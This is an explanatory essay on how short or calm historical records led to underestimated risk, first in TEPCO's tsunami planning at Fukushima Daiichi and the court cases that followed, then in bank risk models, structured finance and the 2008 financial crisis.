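On May 24, 1960, a tsunami from a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile crossed the Pacific and raised the water at Onahama Port, about 50 kilometers south of the site, to 3.122 meters. TEPCO took that figure as the height of the largest tsunami the plant had to withstand, and it was still the official design basis in March 2011. TEPCO's engineers measured heights from a datum at the port, 0.7 meters below mean sea level, and the plant heights given here use the same datum.

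The site originally stood 30 to 35 meters above sea level. TEPCO dug away more than 20 meters of soil and rock, then built Units 1 to 4 at 10 meters, Units 5 and 6 at 13 meters, and the seawater cooling pumps at 4 meters. Digging gave the reactor buildings a firm base on rock, and the lower site made it cheaper to pump seawater and easier to land heavy equipment from ships. The IAEA judged that the cost of the cooling water was the main reason. The choice was sensible if the sea would never rise above about 3 meters.

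In its permit documents, TEPCO listed the damaging earthquakes known near the site, beginning with one in 1611, and described the region as one of the least earthquake-prone in Japan. This is almost purely an argument from a safe record, with T at about 400 years. But on the coast a little farther north, tsunamis had reached as high as 38 meters. That coast has narrow, V-shaped bays that pile the water up, while the shore at Fukushima is almost straight. This gave TEPCO a physical reason to treat its own site differently, but it had no physical reason to assume that a great earthquake could not start offshore.

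The Chilean earthquake and the magnitude 9.2 Alaska earthquake of 1964 both happened where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another at the edge of the Pacific. Japan lies on the same belt, and the IAEA argued that designers could have assumed an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more at the trench off Japan on those grounds alone. TEPCO used the height of the Chilean wave after it had crossed the Pacific, and did not consider how high it would have been if the earthquake had been close to Japan.

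### Two assessments in 2002

In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. Engineers start with a fixed list of places where earthquakes can raise a tsunami. For each place, they vary the position, depth and angle of the fault, simulate the wave, and keep the worst result. TEPCO ran 145 simulations. The worst result, 5.7 meters at the plant, came from a repeat of a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, with its magnitude rounded up to 8. TEPCO raised the motors of its seawater pumps.

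The society had based its list of earthquake sources on historical tsunamis. The list included no source in the deep trench facing the plant, because nobody had a record of a large earthquake there. An engineer could be as cautious as possible about every earthquake on the list and still not consider a large one in that trench.

In July of the same year the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a long-term evaluation of the same coast. It concluded that a tsunami earthquake, which raises a much larger wave than its shaking would suggest, could happen at about magnitude 8 anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima.

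After the accident, the government's investigation committee asked several seismologists what they had believed before it. Their answers appear in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the committee's final report published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. None had expected a magnitude 9 earthquake in the Japan Trench. One reason was a theory that earthquakes that large occur where the sinking plate is young and light, as off Chile. The other was a general belief that earthquakes repeat past patterns, so that "what had not happened in the past would not happen in the future." Based on four centuries of records, they thought the zone nearer the coast off Fukushima could produce an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 at most.

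Experts disagreed about tsunami earthquakes in the Japan Trench. Kunihiko Shimazaki, who chaired Japan's Coordinating Committee for Earthquake Prediction, supported the long-term evaluation. He argued that the record was too short for anyone to rule out an earthquake off Fukushima. He also argued that the theory about young plates did not apply to tsunami earthquakes, because they start where the plates grip each other weakly. Shimazaki withdrew this second argument after the 2011 earthquake raised its tsunami where the grip was strong, but his point about the length of the record did not depend on it.

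The Central Disaster Management Council, which plans Japan's defenses against natural disasters, decided not to use the evaluation. Its expert panel met 17 times between 2003 and 2006. The panel's staff proposed sorting the trench into zones with frequent large earthquakes, zones with few and zones with none on record, and planning for the first two. They put off a decision on the zones with no record, and the final report left out the tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. This was a reasonable way to divide a limited budget among towns, since those with frequent tsunamis need seawalls most urgently. It was less suited to a nuclear plant, which has to survive even a rare flood that a town could rebuild after.

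### The 2008 calculation

In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated the tsunami heights that the long-term evaluation implied for the plant. The evaluation had not specified how the sea floor would move, so they used the movement from the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake, which had struck more than 100 kilometers to the north, and placed it off Fukushima. The calculated heights were 8.4 to 10.2 meters in front of the reactors and 15.7 meters at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 meters.

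They also modeled the Jogan tsunami of 869. In 2001 researchers had put its height on the Fukushima coast at only 2 to 4 meters. Surveys in Miyagi and Fukushima prefectures then traced how far inland it had left sand, and in 2008 Kenji Satake and colleagues proposed a tsunami source that stretched from off Miyagi to off Fukushima. With that source, TEPCO calculated a height of 8.7 to 9.2 meters.

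The Jogan result was less alarming than the other because the water would have stayed below the reactor buildings, which stood on ground at 10 meters. It would still have covered the seawater pumps at 4 meters. According to *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), TEPCO and its regulator both knew that losing those pumps could damage the reactor cores. They had also known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all its electricity.

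The figures in the table come from the IAEA's technical volume, which dates the 15.7-meter result to 2008 in its detailed account and to 2009 in one line of its summary.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Water level at Onahama after the 1960 Chilean earthquake | 3.1 m | Put pumps at 4 m and reactors at 10 and 13 m |
| 2002 | Engineering society's method | 5.7 m | Raised the pump motors |
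| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 m and about 5 m | Judged that no change was necessary |
| 2008 | Government's long-term evaluation | 8.4–10.2 m at the pumps, up to 15.7 m on the site | Asked the engineering society to review the sources |
| 2008 | Jogan tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m | Searched for more sand and asked for a review |
| 2009 | Engineering society's method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised the pumps again |

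By TEPCO's figures, the tsunami that hit the plant on March 11, 2011, was 13.1 meters high, and the water on the site reached 15.5 meters. The parliamentary commission's cross-section of the site shows the flood at 14 meters. The height calculated from the borrowed earthquake was nearly right, but partly by chance. The real earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, was far larger. It ruptured several stretches of the fault, and the separate waves reached Fukushima Daiichi at almost the same time and reinforced one another. No one had foreseen that effect, and the society's method did not allow for it.

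TEPCO also estimated the probability of large tsunamis. In 2006 its engineers tested an experimental method from the society and presented the result at a conference. They put the chance of a tsunami above 10 meters at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. TEPCO did not treat these figures as real frequencies. But the government's committee found that the company had also put the chance of a tsunami above its design figure at about 1 in 10,000 per year, and had concluded from this that tsunamis added little to the risk of core damage.

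A 400-year record cannot support a figure that low, just as 24 flights could not support the shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The figure had to come from a model of where earthquakes start. The society's method accounted for the disagreement over whether a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench by giving some weight to each view. The result therefore depended on how much weight each view received, which was itself in dispute.

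### Waiting for the review

After the 2008 result, TEPCO asked the civil engineers' society to revise its source models. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, the Jogan calculation was made in December 2008, and TEPCO also asked the society in February 2009 to consider the Jogan tsunami. Satake explained the research that month to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. A joint working group raised the Jogan earthquake in June while discussing TEPCO's interim safety review. In July the regulator accepted the review and expected TEPCO to respond as the research came in.

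TEPCO then drilled five holes near its two Fukushima plants to look for sand left by the Jogan tsunami. It found tsunami deposits in the two northern holes but not in the three southern ones. This did not fit the proposed source well, so TEPCO planned more surveys. In August 2010 it set up a working group on tsunami measures. While the reviews continued, it did nothing at the plant to prepare for a tsunami of 9 meters or 15. The safety reports on Units 3, 4 and 5 that it had sent the regulator by the end of 2010 did not evaluate tsunamis, and the plan was to do so by 2016.

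On March 7, 2011, four days before the earthquake, TEPCO met with the regulator to discuss the estimates. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed the agency's earthquake-safety section, later said that he saw the figures for the first time that day and told the company to respond quickly if they were true. A TEPCO spokeswoman said that the government had not ordered any immediate action and that none of the findings were conclusive.

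TEPCO later gave the IAEA five reasons for having waited:

- There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima.
- The society's method was the national standard, and other utilities used it too.
- The disaster council and the two prefectures had not assumed a source off the plant either.
- Japanese scientists did not think an earthquake above magnitude 9 was credible in the trench.
- The Jogan tsunami needed more study.

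Most of these five reasons depended on the same short history. The society had taken its sources from past tsunamis, and the disaster council had set aside the zones with no recorded earthquake. The scientists had a theory about plates, but they also reasoned from what had happened before. TEPCO had therefore relied on the same 400 quiet years both directly and through three other groups, so the groups' agreement added little evidence.

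### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

The tsunami also struck other nuclear plants on the coast, and all their operating reactors shut down safely. Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant stands about 120 kilometers north of Fukushima Daiichi. In 1970 its designers consulted the historical literature, as TEPCO had, and estimated an even lower tsunami height of 2 to 3 meters. But they put the main buildings at an elevation of 14.8 meters. The company raised its estimate to 9.1 meters in 1987 and to 13.6 meters in 2002, and neither increase required any action because the ground was already higher. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 meters at the plant.

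Onagawa's designers had a stronger warning than TEPCO's because they were building on a coast of narrow bays with a history of great tsunamis. Their margin turned out to be only one meter, but the high ground still protected the plant from an error in the estimate. If the plant had been built at 10 meters, Tohoku Electric would have learned in 2002 that the site could flood, and would have faced the decision that TEPCO faced in 2008.

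The Japan Atomic Power Company's 2002 tsunami estimate for its Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima, was 4.9 meters. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture published a new tsunami scenario for its disaster plans, with a height of 5.7 meters. The company then decided to build a 7-meter wall around the emergency seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 meters there, above the 2002 estimate but below the top of the wall.

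TEPCO checked the same scenario and found that it produced a tsunami of only 4.7 meters at Fukushima Daiichi, less than the 5.7 meters it had prepared for. TEPCO had raised its pumps when an official estimate exceeded its defenses, but it did not act on an estimate from a disputed source. The scenario at Tokai Daini also required much less work, since building a wall around a pump room is a small job compared with keeping 15 meters of water out of a whole site.

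TEPCO could have taken cheaper precautions, and had already taken one at Fukushima Daini, its other plant in the prefecture, where it made buildings watertight after the 2002 reassessment. Watertight rooms and a spare power supply on the hill might have kept the pumps and controls running even with the site flooded. TEPCO could have installed them without first settling whether the trench off Fukushima could produce a large tsunami.

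### Could TEPCO have known?

James Acton and Mark Hibbs argue in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that the accident could have been prevented. They found three failings in the handling of the tsunami risk: TEPCO and the regulator paid too little attention to evidence that great tsunamis flooded the region about once in a thousand years, TEPCO did not follow up the 2008 simulations, and the regulator did not check TEPCO's modeling. The tsunami specialists Costas Synolakis and Utku Kânoğlu also concluded that the accident was preventable, in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (2015). They add that plants close to one another had inexplicably different design conditions, and they think TEPCO's calculations contained mistakes that almost nobody with experience in tsunami engineering would have made. They count the research on giant earthquakes that followed the Indian Ocean tsunami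 of December 2004 among the neglected evidence.

The IAEA was more guarded about blame but concluded that historical data alone, however complete, cannot establish a design basis. Its technical volume found that the conservative practice of the 1970s, or a comparison with Chile and Alaska, would have produced a tsunami estimate close to the 2008 result. This counts strongly against TEPCO because it does not depend on later scientific discoveries. The parliament's commission went furthest, calling the accident "manmade" and accusing TEPCO, the regulators and the government of collusion. It said the regulator had told the operators that they need not plan for a long loss of power because it was improbable, and had then asked them to write the justification.

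Defenders of TEPCO's delay can point to uncertainty in the science. Seismologists disagreed about the long-term evaluation, and the Cabinet Office had insisted on a preface warning of its poor data and the errors in its predictions. The council responsible for disaster planning had declined to use it. The 15.7-meter figure came from an earthquake that TEPCO's own staff had moved down the coast for the exercise, and the Jogan model fitted only some of the boreholes. Defenders can also argue that a company can't rebuild a power station for every alarming hypothesis it receives.

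Outcome bias also plays a part here. If the earthquake had come in 2040, few people would remember the 2008 calculation. But the critics' best evidence dates from before the accident, and the defense answers only part of their case. Doubt about the trench was a good reason to hesitate over an expensive seawall, but a much weaker reason to leave the emergency power in basements while the experts deliberated. The IAEA advises plants to take interim measures when a new estimate exceeds the old one and nobody yet knows which is right.

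### The courts

Japanese judges have had to answer several different questions about the accident. The 2002 evaluation has been at the center of most of them.

In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, about $92 billion, in a shareholder suit. The judges found the evaluation reliable. They also found that the company could have made important rooms watertight in about two years, and that the executives had done nothing for longer than that, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022).

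Both of the main court decisions of 2025 instead favored the executives. On March 5 the Supreme Court found two of them, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, not guilty in the criminal case over the deaths that followed the accident. A third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* by CNIC, a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power. On June 6 the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13.3 trillion yen award. The shareholders had argued that the executives should have heeded the research and, for instance, put an emergency power source on higher ground (Taipei Times, 2025).

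Presiding Judge Toshikazu Kino agreed that TEPCO should have respected the evaluation. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, the judge held that it did not give the company enough basis to start building quickly, and that the tsunami was "not foreseeable." MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court did not regard the long-term predictions as "pressing data." The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

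Evacuees have done better against TEPCO, though the sums are small. Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for damage whether or not it was negligent, so these awards do not settle what TEPCO could have foreseen. On September 2, 2026, the Osaka District Court awarded about 90 million yen to some of 221 plaintiffs, who had asked for 2.9 billion. It dismissed their claim against the state, finding that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) quotes an evacuee who said that courts had followed the Supreme Court's precedent ever since 2022. On October 16, the Sendai High Court ordered TEPCO to pay in another suit (Caixin, *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手*, 2026). Later that month, the Tokyo District Court awarded 63 million yen to 212 residents, an average of about 300,000 yen each, according to Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상"*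 (2026).

A court's refusal to punish executives for not acting on a disputed forecast does not mean that ignoring it was good engineering. Criminal guilt requires clear proof, and directors have some freedom to make mistakes. In a plant's safety case, the operator ought to have to show that the site will stay dry. The High Court's finding does, however, count against the critics' strongest claim, that the danger was plain to anyone who looked.

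### A short record and a long postponement

The historical record showed no great local tsunami, and Fukushima's original designers assumed the future would be like the past. They left out the margin that engineers elsewhere added for events older than the records. Most of the industry in Japan did the same, and in the 1960s nobody had the sand surveys or computer simulations to contradict them.

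From 2002 there was a reason to think that the next 400 years might differ from the last, and the absence of earlier earthquakes became a reason to doubt that warning. By 2008 TEPCO was postponing the question of whether the plant was safe from 15 meters of water, more than arguing that it was, and the uneventful record made the delay seem free of risk. This differed from normalization of deviance at NASA, where engineers reviewed damage that had already happened and formally accepted it, because TEPCO's managers had only calculations of flooding to consider.

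The risk of waiting was small in any one year, which helps to explain why they waited. If the plant faced a thousand-year flood, the chance of one in the three years after the 2008 calculation was about 0.3 percent. By 2016, when the missing tsunami evaluation was planned, it would have been about 0.8 percent. But the annual risk would still have been ten times the usual limit for nuclear plants.

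TEPCO also held the new evidence to a much higher standard than the old. It wanted an agreed source model and a consistent set of boreholes before it would spend money to act on the long-term evaluation or the evidence of the Jogan tsunami. It never asked for proof that 400 years of records were enough to judge the hazard. If floods of that size came about once in a thousand years, there was a two-in-three chance that the records would contain none.

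## Risk models fitted to calm years: the crisis of 2008

Unlike TEPCO, which had too few earthquakes on record to judge its hazard, the banks of the 2000s had millions of prices and loan histories, but most of them came from the same few good years. Risk managers used this data in statistical models to estimate how much money the bank might lose, and reported the estimates to their boards. The estimates depended heavily on the calibration window, the period of past data used to fit the model. If the window covered only calm years, the reported risk was low, however much data there was.

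### Value at Risk

By 1989 Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of JP Morgan, wanted a daily report on how much the bank could lose if the next day went fairly badly, according to Haldane. Value at Risk, or VaR, became the usual measure of this. A bank's one-day VaR at 99 percent is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators later used VaR to set the capital that banks must hold against trading losses. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first.

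Suppose a bank owns $100 million of shares and looks at how much their value changed on each of the last 250 trading days, about a year. The standard deviation measures the typical size of these changes. If the changes follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the loss will exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1 percent of days. The table shows the result for a calm year and a turbulent one.

| | Calm window | Turbulent window |
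|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of daily changes | 0.5% | 2% |
| One-day VaR at 99 percent | $1.2 million | $4.7 million |
| Expected frequency of a $5 million loss | Once in about 500 billion billion years | One day in 161 |

The shares are the same in both columns. A manager who used the calm window would consider a $5 million loss impossible, while one who used the turbulent window would expect one about every eight months.

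A bank can avoid assuming a bell curve by ranking the 250 daily results and taking the third-worst loss as its VaR. But a VaR calculated this way can never be larger than the worst loss in the window. With either method, VaR is only a threshold, and the loss on the one bad day in 100 may be far larger.

In *The Turner Review* (2009), the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, reported that banks often fitted their risk models to as little as 12 months of data. It thought even ten years of data would probably not have revealed the scale of the risks. Large market moves happen far more often than the bell curve predicts, a property statisticians call fat tails. The models also left out the possibility that many banks would sell at once.

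Haldane compared the years from October 1998 to June 2007, which he called the "Golden Decade," with records that in some cases went back to the 17th century. Over the long run, British economic growth had a standard deviation four times as large as in the Golden Decade, and inflation had one seven times as large. By the standards of the Golden Decade, the worst month for British shares during the South Sea Bubble of 1720 would have been a 12.7-standard-deviation event. Haldane also calculated VaRs for several British banks from their own share prices. When he extended the data past July 2007 to include the crisis, the VaRs rose by almost 60 percent on average.

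RiskMetrics Group (2009), a firm that sold advice based on JP Morgan's method, replied that the FSA had given the wrong reasons for setting VaR aside. The firm had a commercial interest in VaR, but it also gave what it considered good reasons not to rely on it. VaR can be useful for its original purpose, estimating the loss on an ordinary bad day tomorrow. Banks and regulators also used it to decide how much capital a bank needed to survive a crisis, and data from a period without a crisis contain little information about that.

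### "25-standard-deviation moves"

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that one of its large hedge funds had lost 27 percent of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Commentators took this to mean an event that should happen once in 100,000 years.

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* how often large losses should occur under the bell curve. A loss of three standard deviations should occur on about one trading day in three years, and a loss of five on one day in about 14,000 years. The expected wait for a loss of eight is far longer than the age of the universe, and for a loss of 25 it is about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. A 25-standard-deviation loss on a given day is about as likely as winning the British national lottery 21 or 22 times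 in a row. They concluded that Goldman was either incredibly unlucky or incompetent.

The estimated odds of a 25-standard-deviation loss depend heavily on the choice of curve. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has fat tails, such a loss should occur about once in 300 years. Dowd and colleagues underestimated this effect when they dismissed the defense that real markets have fat tails, arguing that even a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times greater would make no practical difference. Fat tails still do not explain several such losses in a row, if the days are independent. A simpler explanation is that the market had become much more volatile than in Goldman's calibration window. If the true standard deviation had risen tenfold, a 25-standard-deviation day would be a 2.5-standard-deviation day, which should occur about once in 161 trading days under the bell curve. The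 chance of three in a row would still be only about 1 in 4 million on independent days, but that is vastly more likely than three at 25 standard deviations.

Viniar's successor, Harvey Schwartz, made a similar remark in January 2015, when the Swiss franc jumped. Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements* quotes him as calling the jump "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move." The Swiss central bank had been holding the franc down against the euro since 2011 and had just stopped. Its policy had produced the earlier calm, so the price data could not show how far the franc would move once the policy ended.

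### Cutting a pool into tranches

A bank could cut a pool of mortgages into tranches, claims that bear losses in a fixed order, instead of selling equal shares that were each as risky as the average loan. The junior tranche loses money first, and the senior tranche loses nothing until losses have wiped out the tranches below it. Banks also cut up pools of bonds and other debts, and called the results collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs.

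Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explained the method with two bonds. Each pays $1 or, with a probability of 10 percent, nothing. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims. The junior claim pays only if neither bond defaults, and the senior claim pays unless both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10 percent of the time, and the bank has made nothing safer. In general, if each bond defaults with probability p and the correlation between defaults is ρ, the chance that both default is

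p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation of defaults | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two chances always add to 20 percent, because cutting the pool moves risk from one investor to another without removing any. If a third bond is added and defaults are independent, the top claim fails only 0.1 percent of the time, and two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than the bonds.

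Larger loan pools let banks turn risky loans into securities with the top credit rating, AAA. About 60 percent of the world's structured products had that rating, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bond issues. But the rating agencies could justify these ratings only if they knew how likely the borrowers were to default together.

### The Gaussian copula

A pool of 5,000 mortgages contains more than 12 million pairs of borrowers, and nobody can estimate a separate correlation for each. David X. Li, a financial modeler, borrowed the copula from actuarial science, a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) traces its history. The title comes from the 2009 Wired article *Recipe for Disaster*, in which the journalist Felix Salmon blamed Li's formula for enormous losses.

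In a common version of the Gaussian copula, the modeler gives each borrower i a score:

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M stands for conditions that all the borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ for borrower i's own luck. Both are random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Borrower i defaults if the score falls below a cutoff, which the modeler sets so that each loan, taken alone, has the right chance of default. The single number ρ has to represent everything that could make borrowers default together, including a fall in house prices.

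Suppose each loan in a very large pool has a 10 percent chance of default, and the common factor M is at a level so bad that it is worse only 1 percent of the time. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, about 28 percent of the loans default. If ρ is 0.5, about 70 percent do. If lenders recover nothing from defaulted loans and the junior tranches absorb the first 30 percent of losses, the senior tranche loses nothing when ρ is 0.1 and more than half its value when ρ is 0.5.

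Coval and colleagues simulated pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of default within five years. The senior tranche, 88 percent of the pool, lost money only after losses exceeded 12 percent of the pool. It earned an AAA rating at a default correlation of 20 percent, but its rating fell to the A range at 40 percent, the BBB range at 60 percent, and BB, which is below investment grade, at 80 percent. The rating of this kind of tranche was much more sensitive to correlation than investors' expected payment, which barely changed.

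Banks also pooled tranches from many deals and cut them up again, which magnified the errors. When Coval and colleagues modeled this with the middle tranches of 40 pools, the new middle tranche also earned an AAA rating, but it lost half its expected payment if the original bonds had a 10 percent chance of default instead of 5. The share of CDOs built from other structured products rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of these CDOs in 2007, and the agencies later cut 27 of them to junk.

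### The missing fall in house prices

House prices had fallen badly in Texas, the Northeast and California (Case 2008), but prices elsewhere had not fallen at the same time, so a pool of mortgages from all over the country appeared well diversified. Nationally, prices rose every year from the mid-1990s to 2006, and, according to Brookings (2016), buyers came to expect further rises even near the peak.

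Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a March 2007 call with Fitch, one of the three main rating agencies. Fitch's staff said their model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low or middle single-digit percentage a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year. They added that the damage from such a fall might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

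Fifty years without a national fall in house prices is a better record than the shuttle's 24 flights, but by the rule of three it cannot exclude a 6 percent chance of a fall each year, or about 27 percent over a five-year investment. Even this calculation treats the years as independent, although house prices tend to move in the same direction for several years.

The record of AAA-rated mortgage-backed securities was also reassuring. Standard & Poor's gave that rating to 6,137 of them between 1978 and 2004. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) reproduces the agency's own count, in which only 0.5 percent were later downgraded and 0.07 percent defaulted. But that record came mostly from older kinds of loan, since subprime mortgages hardly existed before 1998.

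The Swiss bank UBS lost more than $18 billion on American mortgage securities in 2007 and explained why in its *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008). It had kept many of the most senior tranches of CDOs for itself. To calculate VaR, its risk staff relied on the tranches' AAA ratings and on five years of prices that had moved very little. Traders had bought protection against the first 2 to 4 percent of losses on some tranches, which seemed enough based on past prices. The staff then counted those positions as fully hedged, so the positions added nothing to the bank's reported risk.

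The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, on similar tranches. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit responsible, told investors it was hard to see any reasonable scenario in which AIG would lose even one dollar on them. Cassano was talking about eventual defaults, but AIG ran out of cash before most of those happened. Its contracts required it to hand over more collateral if its own credit rating fell, and according to the FSA, a downgrade in September 2008 started a spiral of demands that AIG could not meet.

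The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that, at too many firms, "risk management became risk justification." Six of its ten members endorsed the report. The other four put more weight on causes such as a worldwide credit bubble and government housing policy.

### What the analysts knew

Gerardi and colleagues tested whether investors could have foreseen the wave of foreclosures. They fitted models of how often homeowners default, using only data available at the end of 2004, and then gave the models the actual path of house prices. A model fitted to Massachusetts homes in 2000–2004, when prices only rose, predicted about 85 percent of the foreclosures on subprime purchases made in 2004 and 63 percent of those on purchases made in 2005. A model fitted to data from 1990–2004, which included a fall in prices, did worse, mainly because it gave less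 weight to the extra risk of subprime borrowers. So a modeler with data only from calm years could have roughly estimated how many foreclosures a fall in prices would cause.

The industry's usual data was less informative because it tracked loans instead of homeowners. A struggling borrower might refinance several times before defaulting, and lenders would record every loan but the last as a success. Those earlier loans were near misses, like the shuttle flights that shed foam and returned safely. Analysts also thought that subprime loans from before and after 2001 might not be comparable, which gave them a reason to discount even the short history they had.

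Gerardi and colleagues then read what five large investment banks had written about subprime mortgages in 2004–2006. The banks' analysts understood that falling prices would be disastrous. In August 2005 one bank estimated that a typical deal would lose 17 percent in a "meltdown" in which house prices fell by 5 percent. Three years later, market prices implied a loss of 18.3 percent. But the bank had given the meltdown a probability of only 5 percent, so that scenario added less than one percentage point to the expected loss.

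Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, later described what appears to be the same report and named the bank as Lehman Brothers. In their account, quoted in *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, the meltdown scenario was a fall in prices of 5 percent a year. Lehman's analysts had also put the loss at 11.1 percent if prices stayed flat.

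This evidence shows that some analysts understood the consequences of a price fall despite the calm data, but misjudged its probability. Their databases contained hardly any sustained price falls, so the data could neither support nor exclude their guess of 5 percent. Economists were arguing at the time about whether houses were overpriced, so the analysts also had a reason to doubt that the next few years would be like the last few.

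Some modelers also saw weaknesses in the Gaussian copula before the crisis. *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) reports on eight pre-crisis interviews with modelers. Five of the eight gave a view on the copula, and four of those criticized it, including two who had made important contributions to it. The youngest came closest to defending it but conceded that it underestimated extreme events.

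One of the modelers' complaints was that a pool of loans should have a single correlation, but to match the market prices of its tranches they had to use a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the middle ones. They kept using the copula because other banks used it, which made it convenient for agreeing on prices. A trader whose model differed from that of the bank's risk controllers might not be able to make a trade. If the accountants accepted the model, the trader could also record the whole expected profit of a long-term contract on the first day, which helped determine that year's bonus. MacKenzie and Spears caution that a smaller crisis in 2005 may have influenced even these early interviews.

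### Incentives

Many people blame the crisis on greed more than on faulty inference. Before it began, the Bank of England and the FSA asked banks why their stress tests used such mild scenarios. Haldane recalled one banker's answer that nobody had any incentive to test severe ones. In a crisis that bad, the banker said, staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

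The rating agencies had a conflict of interest because the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. Moody's earned 44 percent of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products. In an April 2007 email quoted by Coval and colleagues, an analyst at a rating agency wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." A committee of central bankers had examined the conflict in 2005 and judged it no worse than in ordinary bonds, because the agencies had reputations to protect.

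Annual bonuses reward people for short clean records. Suppose a trader sells insurance against an event that has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. The chance of five good years in a row is 77 percent, so most such traders will collect five bonuses and look skillful, however much the bank eventually loses. Their records are clean partly because they chose a business whose losses are rare, and employers who promote the traders with the best records will tend to favor this kind of strategy.

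Incentives do not explain everything. The banks had meant to pass the risk to other investors, but the FSA found that most of the losses fell on banks and similar firms that had borrowed heavily. If their executives had known what the tranches were worth, they would have had good reason to sell more of them. Gerardi and colleagues also doubt that lenders' carelessness was the main cause, because the uncertainty about losses came mostly from house prices. As with the managers who launched Challenger, self-interest and sincere belief probably reinforced each other.

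### How confidence enlarged the risk

A bank can borrow more when its measured risk is low. Suppose a bank has $10 million of capital, and regulators require capital of at least three times its VaR. If the bank calculates VaR from the calm window in the earlier example, it can own about $286 million of shares. If volatility then rises to the turbulent level, the same capital supports only about $72 million, so the bank has to sell three-quarters of its shares or raise new capital. If many banks sell at once, prices fall further, volatility rises again and the banks have to sell more.

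The UK's Financial Services Authority found that many banks' assets grew much faster than their capital from about 2003, while their value at risk (VaR) relative to capital did not rise. Measured risk was low in the spring of 2007, just before the crisis began. At one bank in its examples, trading assets made up 57 percent of total assets, but the capital required against market losses was only 0.1 percent of those trading assets.

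Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call such danger endogenous risk, or risk that people create by reacting to one another. They compare it to the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed so much when it opened in 2000 that its operators closed it within days. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to each small sway, and doing so together made the bridge sway more. An engineer who assumed that people walk independently would have calculated that such swaying was almost impossible.

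The economist Hyman Minsky had argued decades earlier that stability leads to instability. In quiet times, lenders gradually move from borrowers who can repay a loan out of income to borrowers who can pay only the interest, and then to borrowers who can keep up only if the price of what they bought keeps rising. Many subprime borrowers who depended on refinancing were in the last group. Using a mathematical model of an economy with a financial sector, Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov later found what they called the volatility paradox. When outside shocks to the economy become smaller, financial firms borrow more, so severe crises can still occur.

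In *Learning from History* (2018), Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer looked for this pattern in stock market data from 60 countries, some of it going back about two centuries. Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, though the level of volatility by itself did not. Credit and borrowing also tended to grow during those periods. This is the best evidence that Minsky's mechanism is general, although banking crises are rare and something else, such as easy money, might cause both the calm and the lending.

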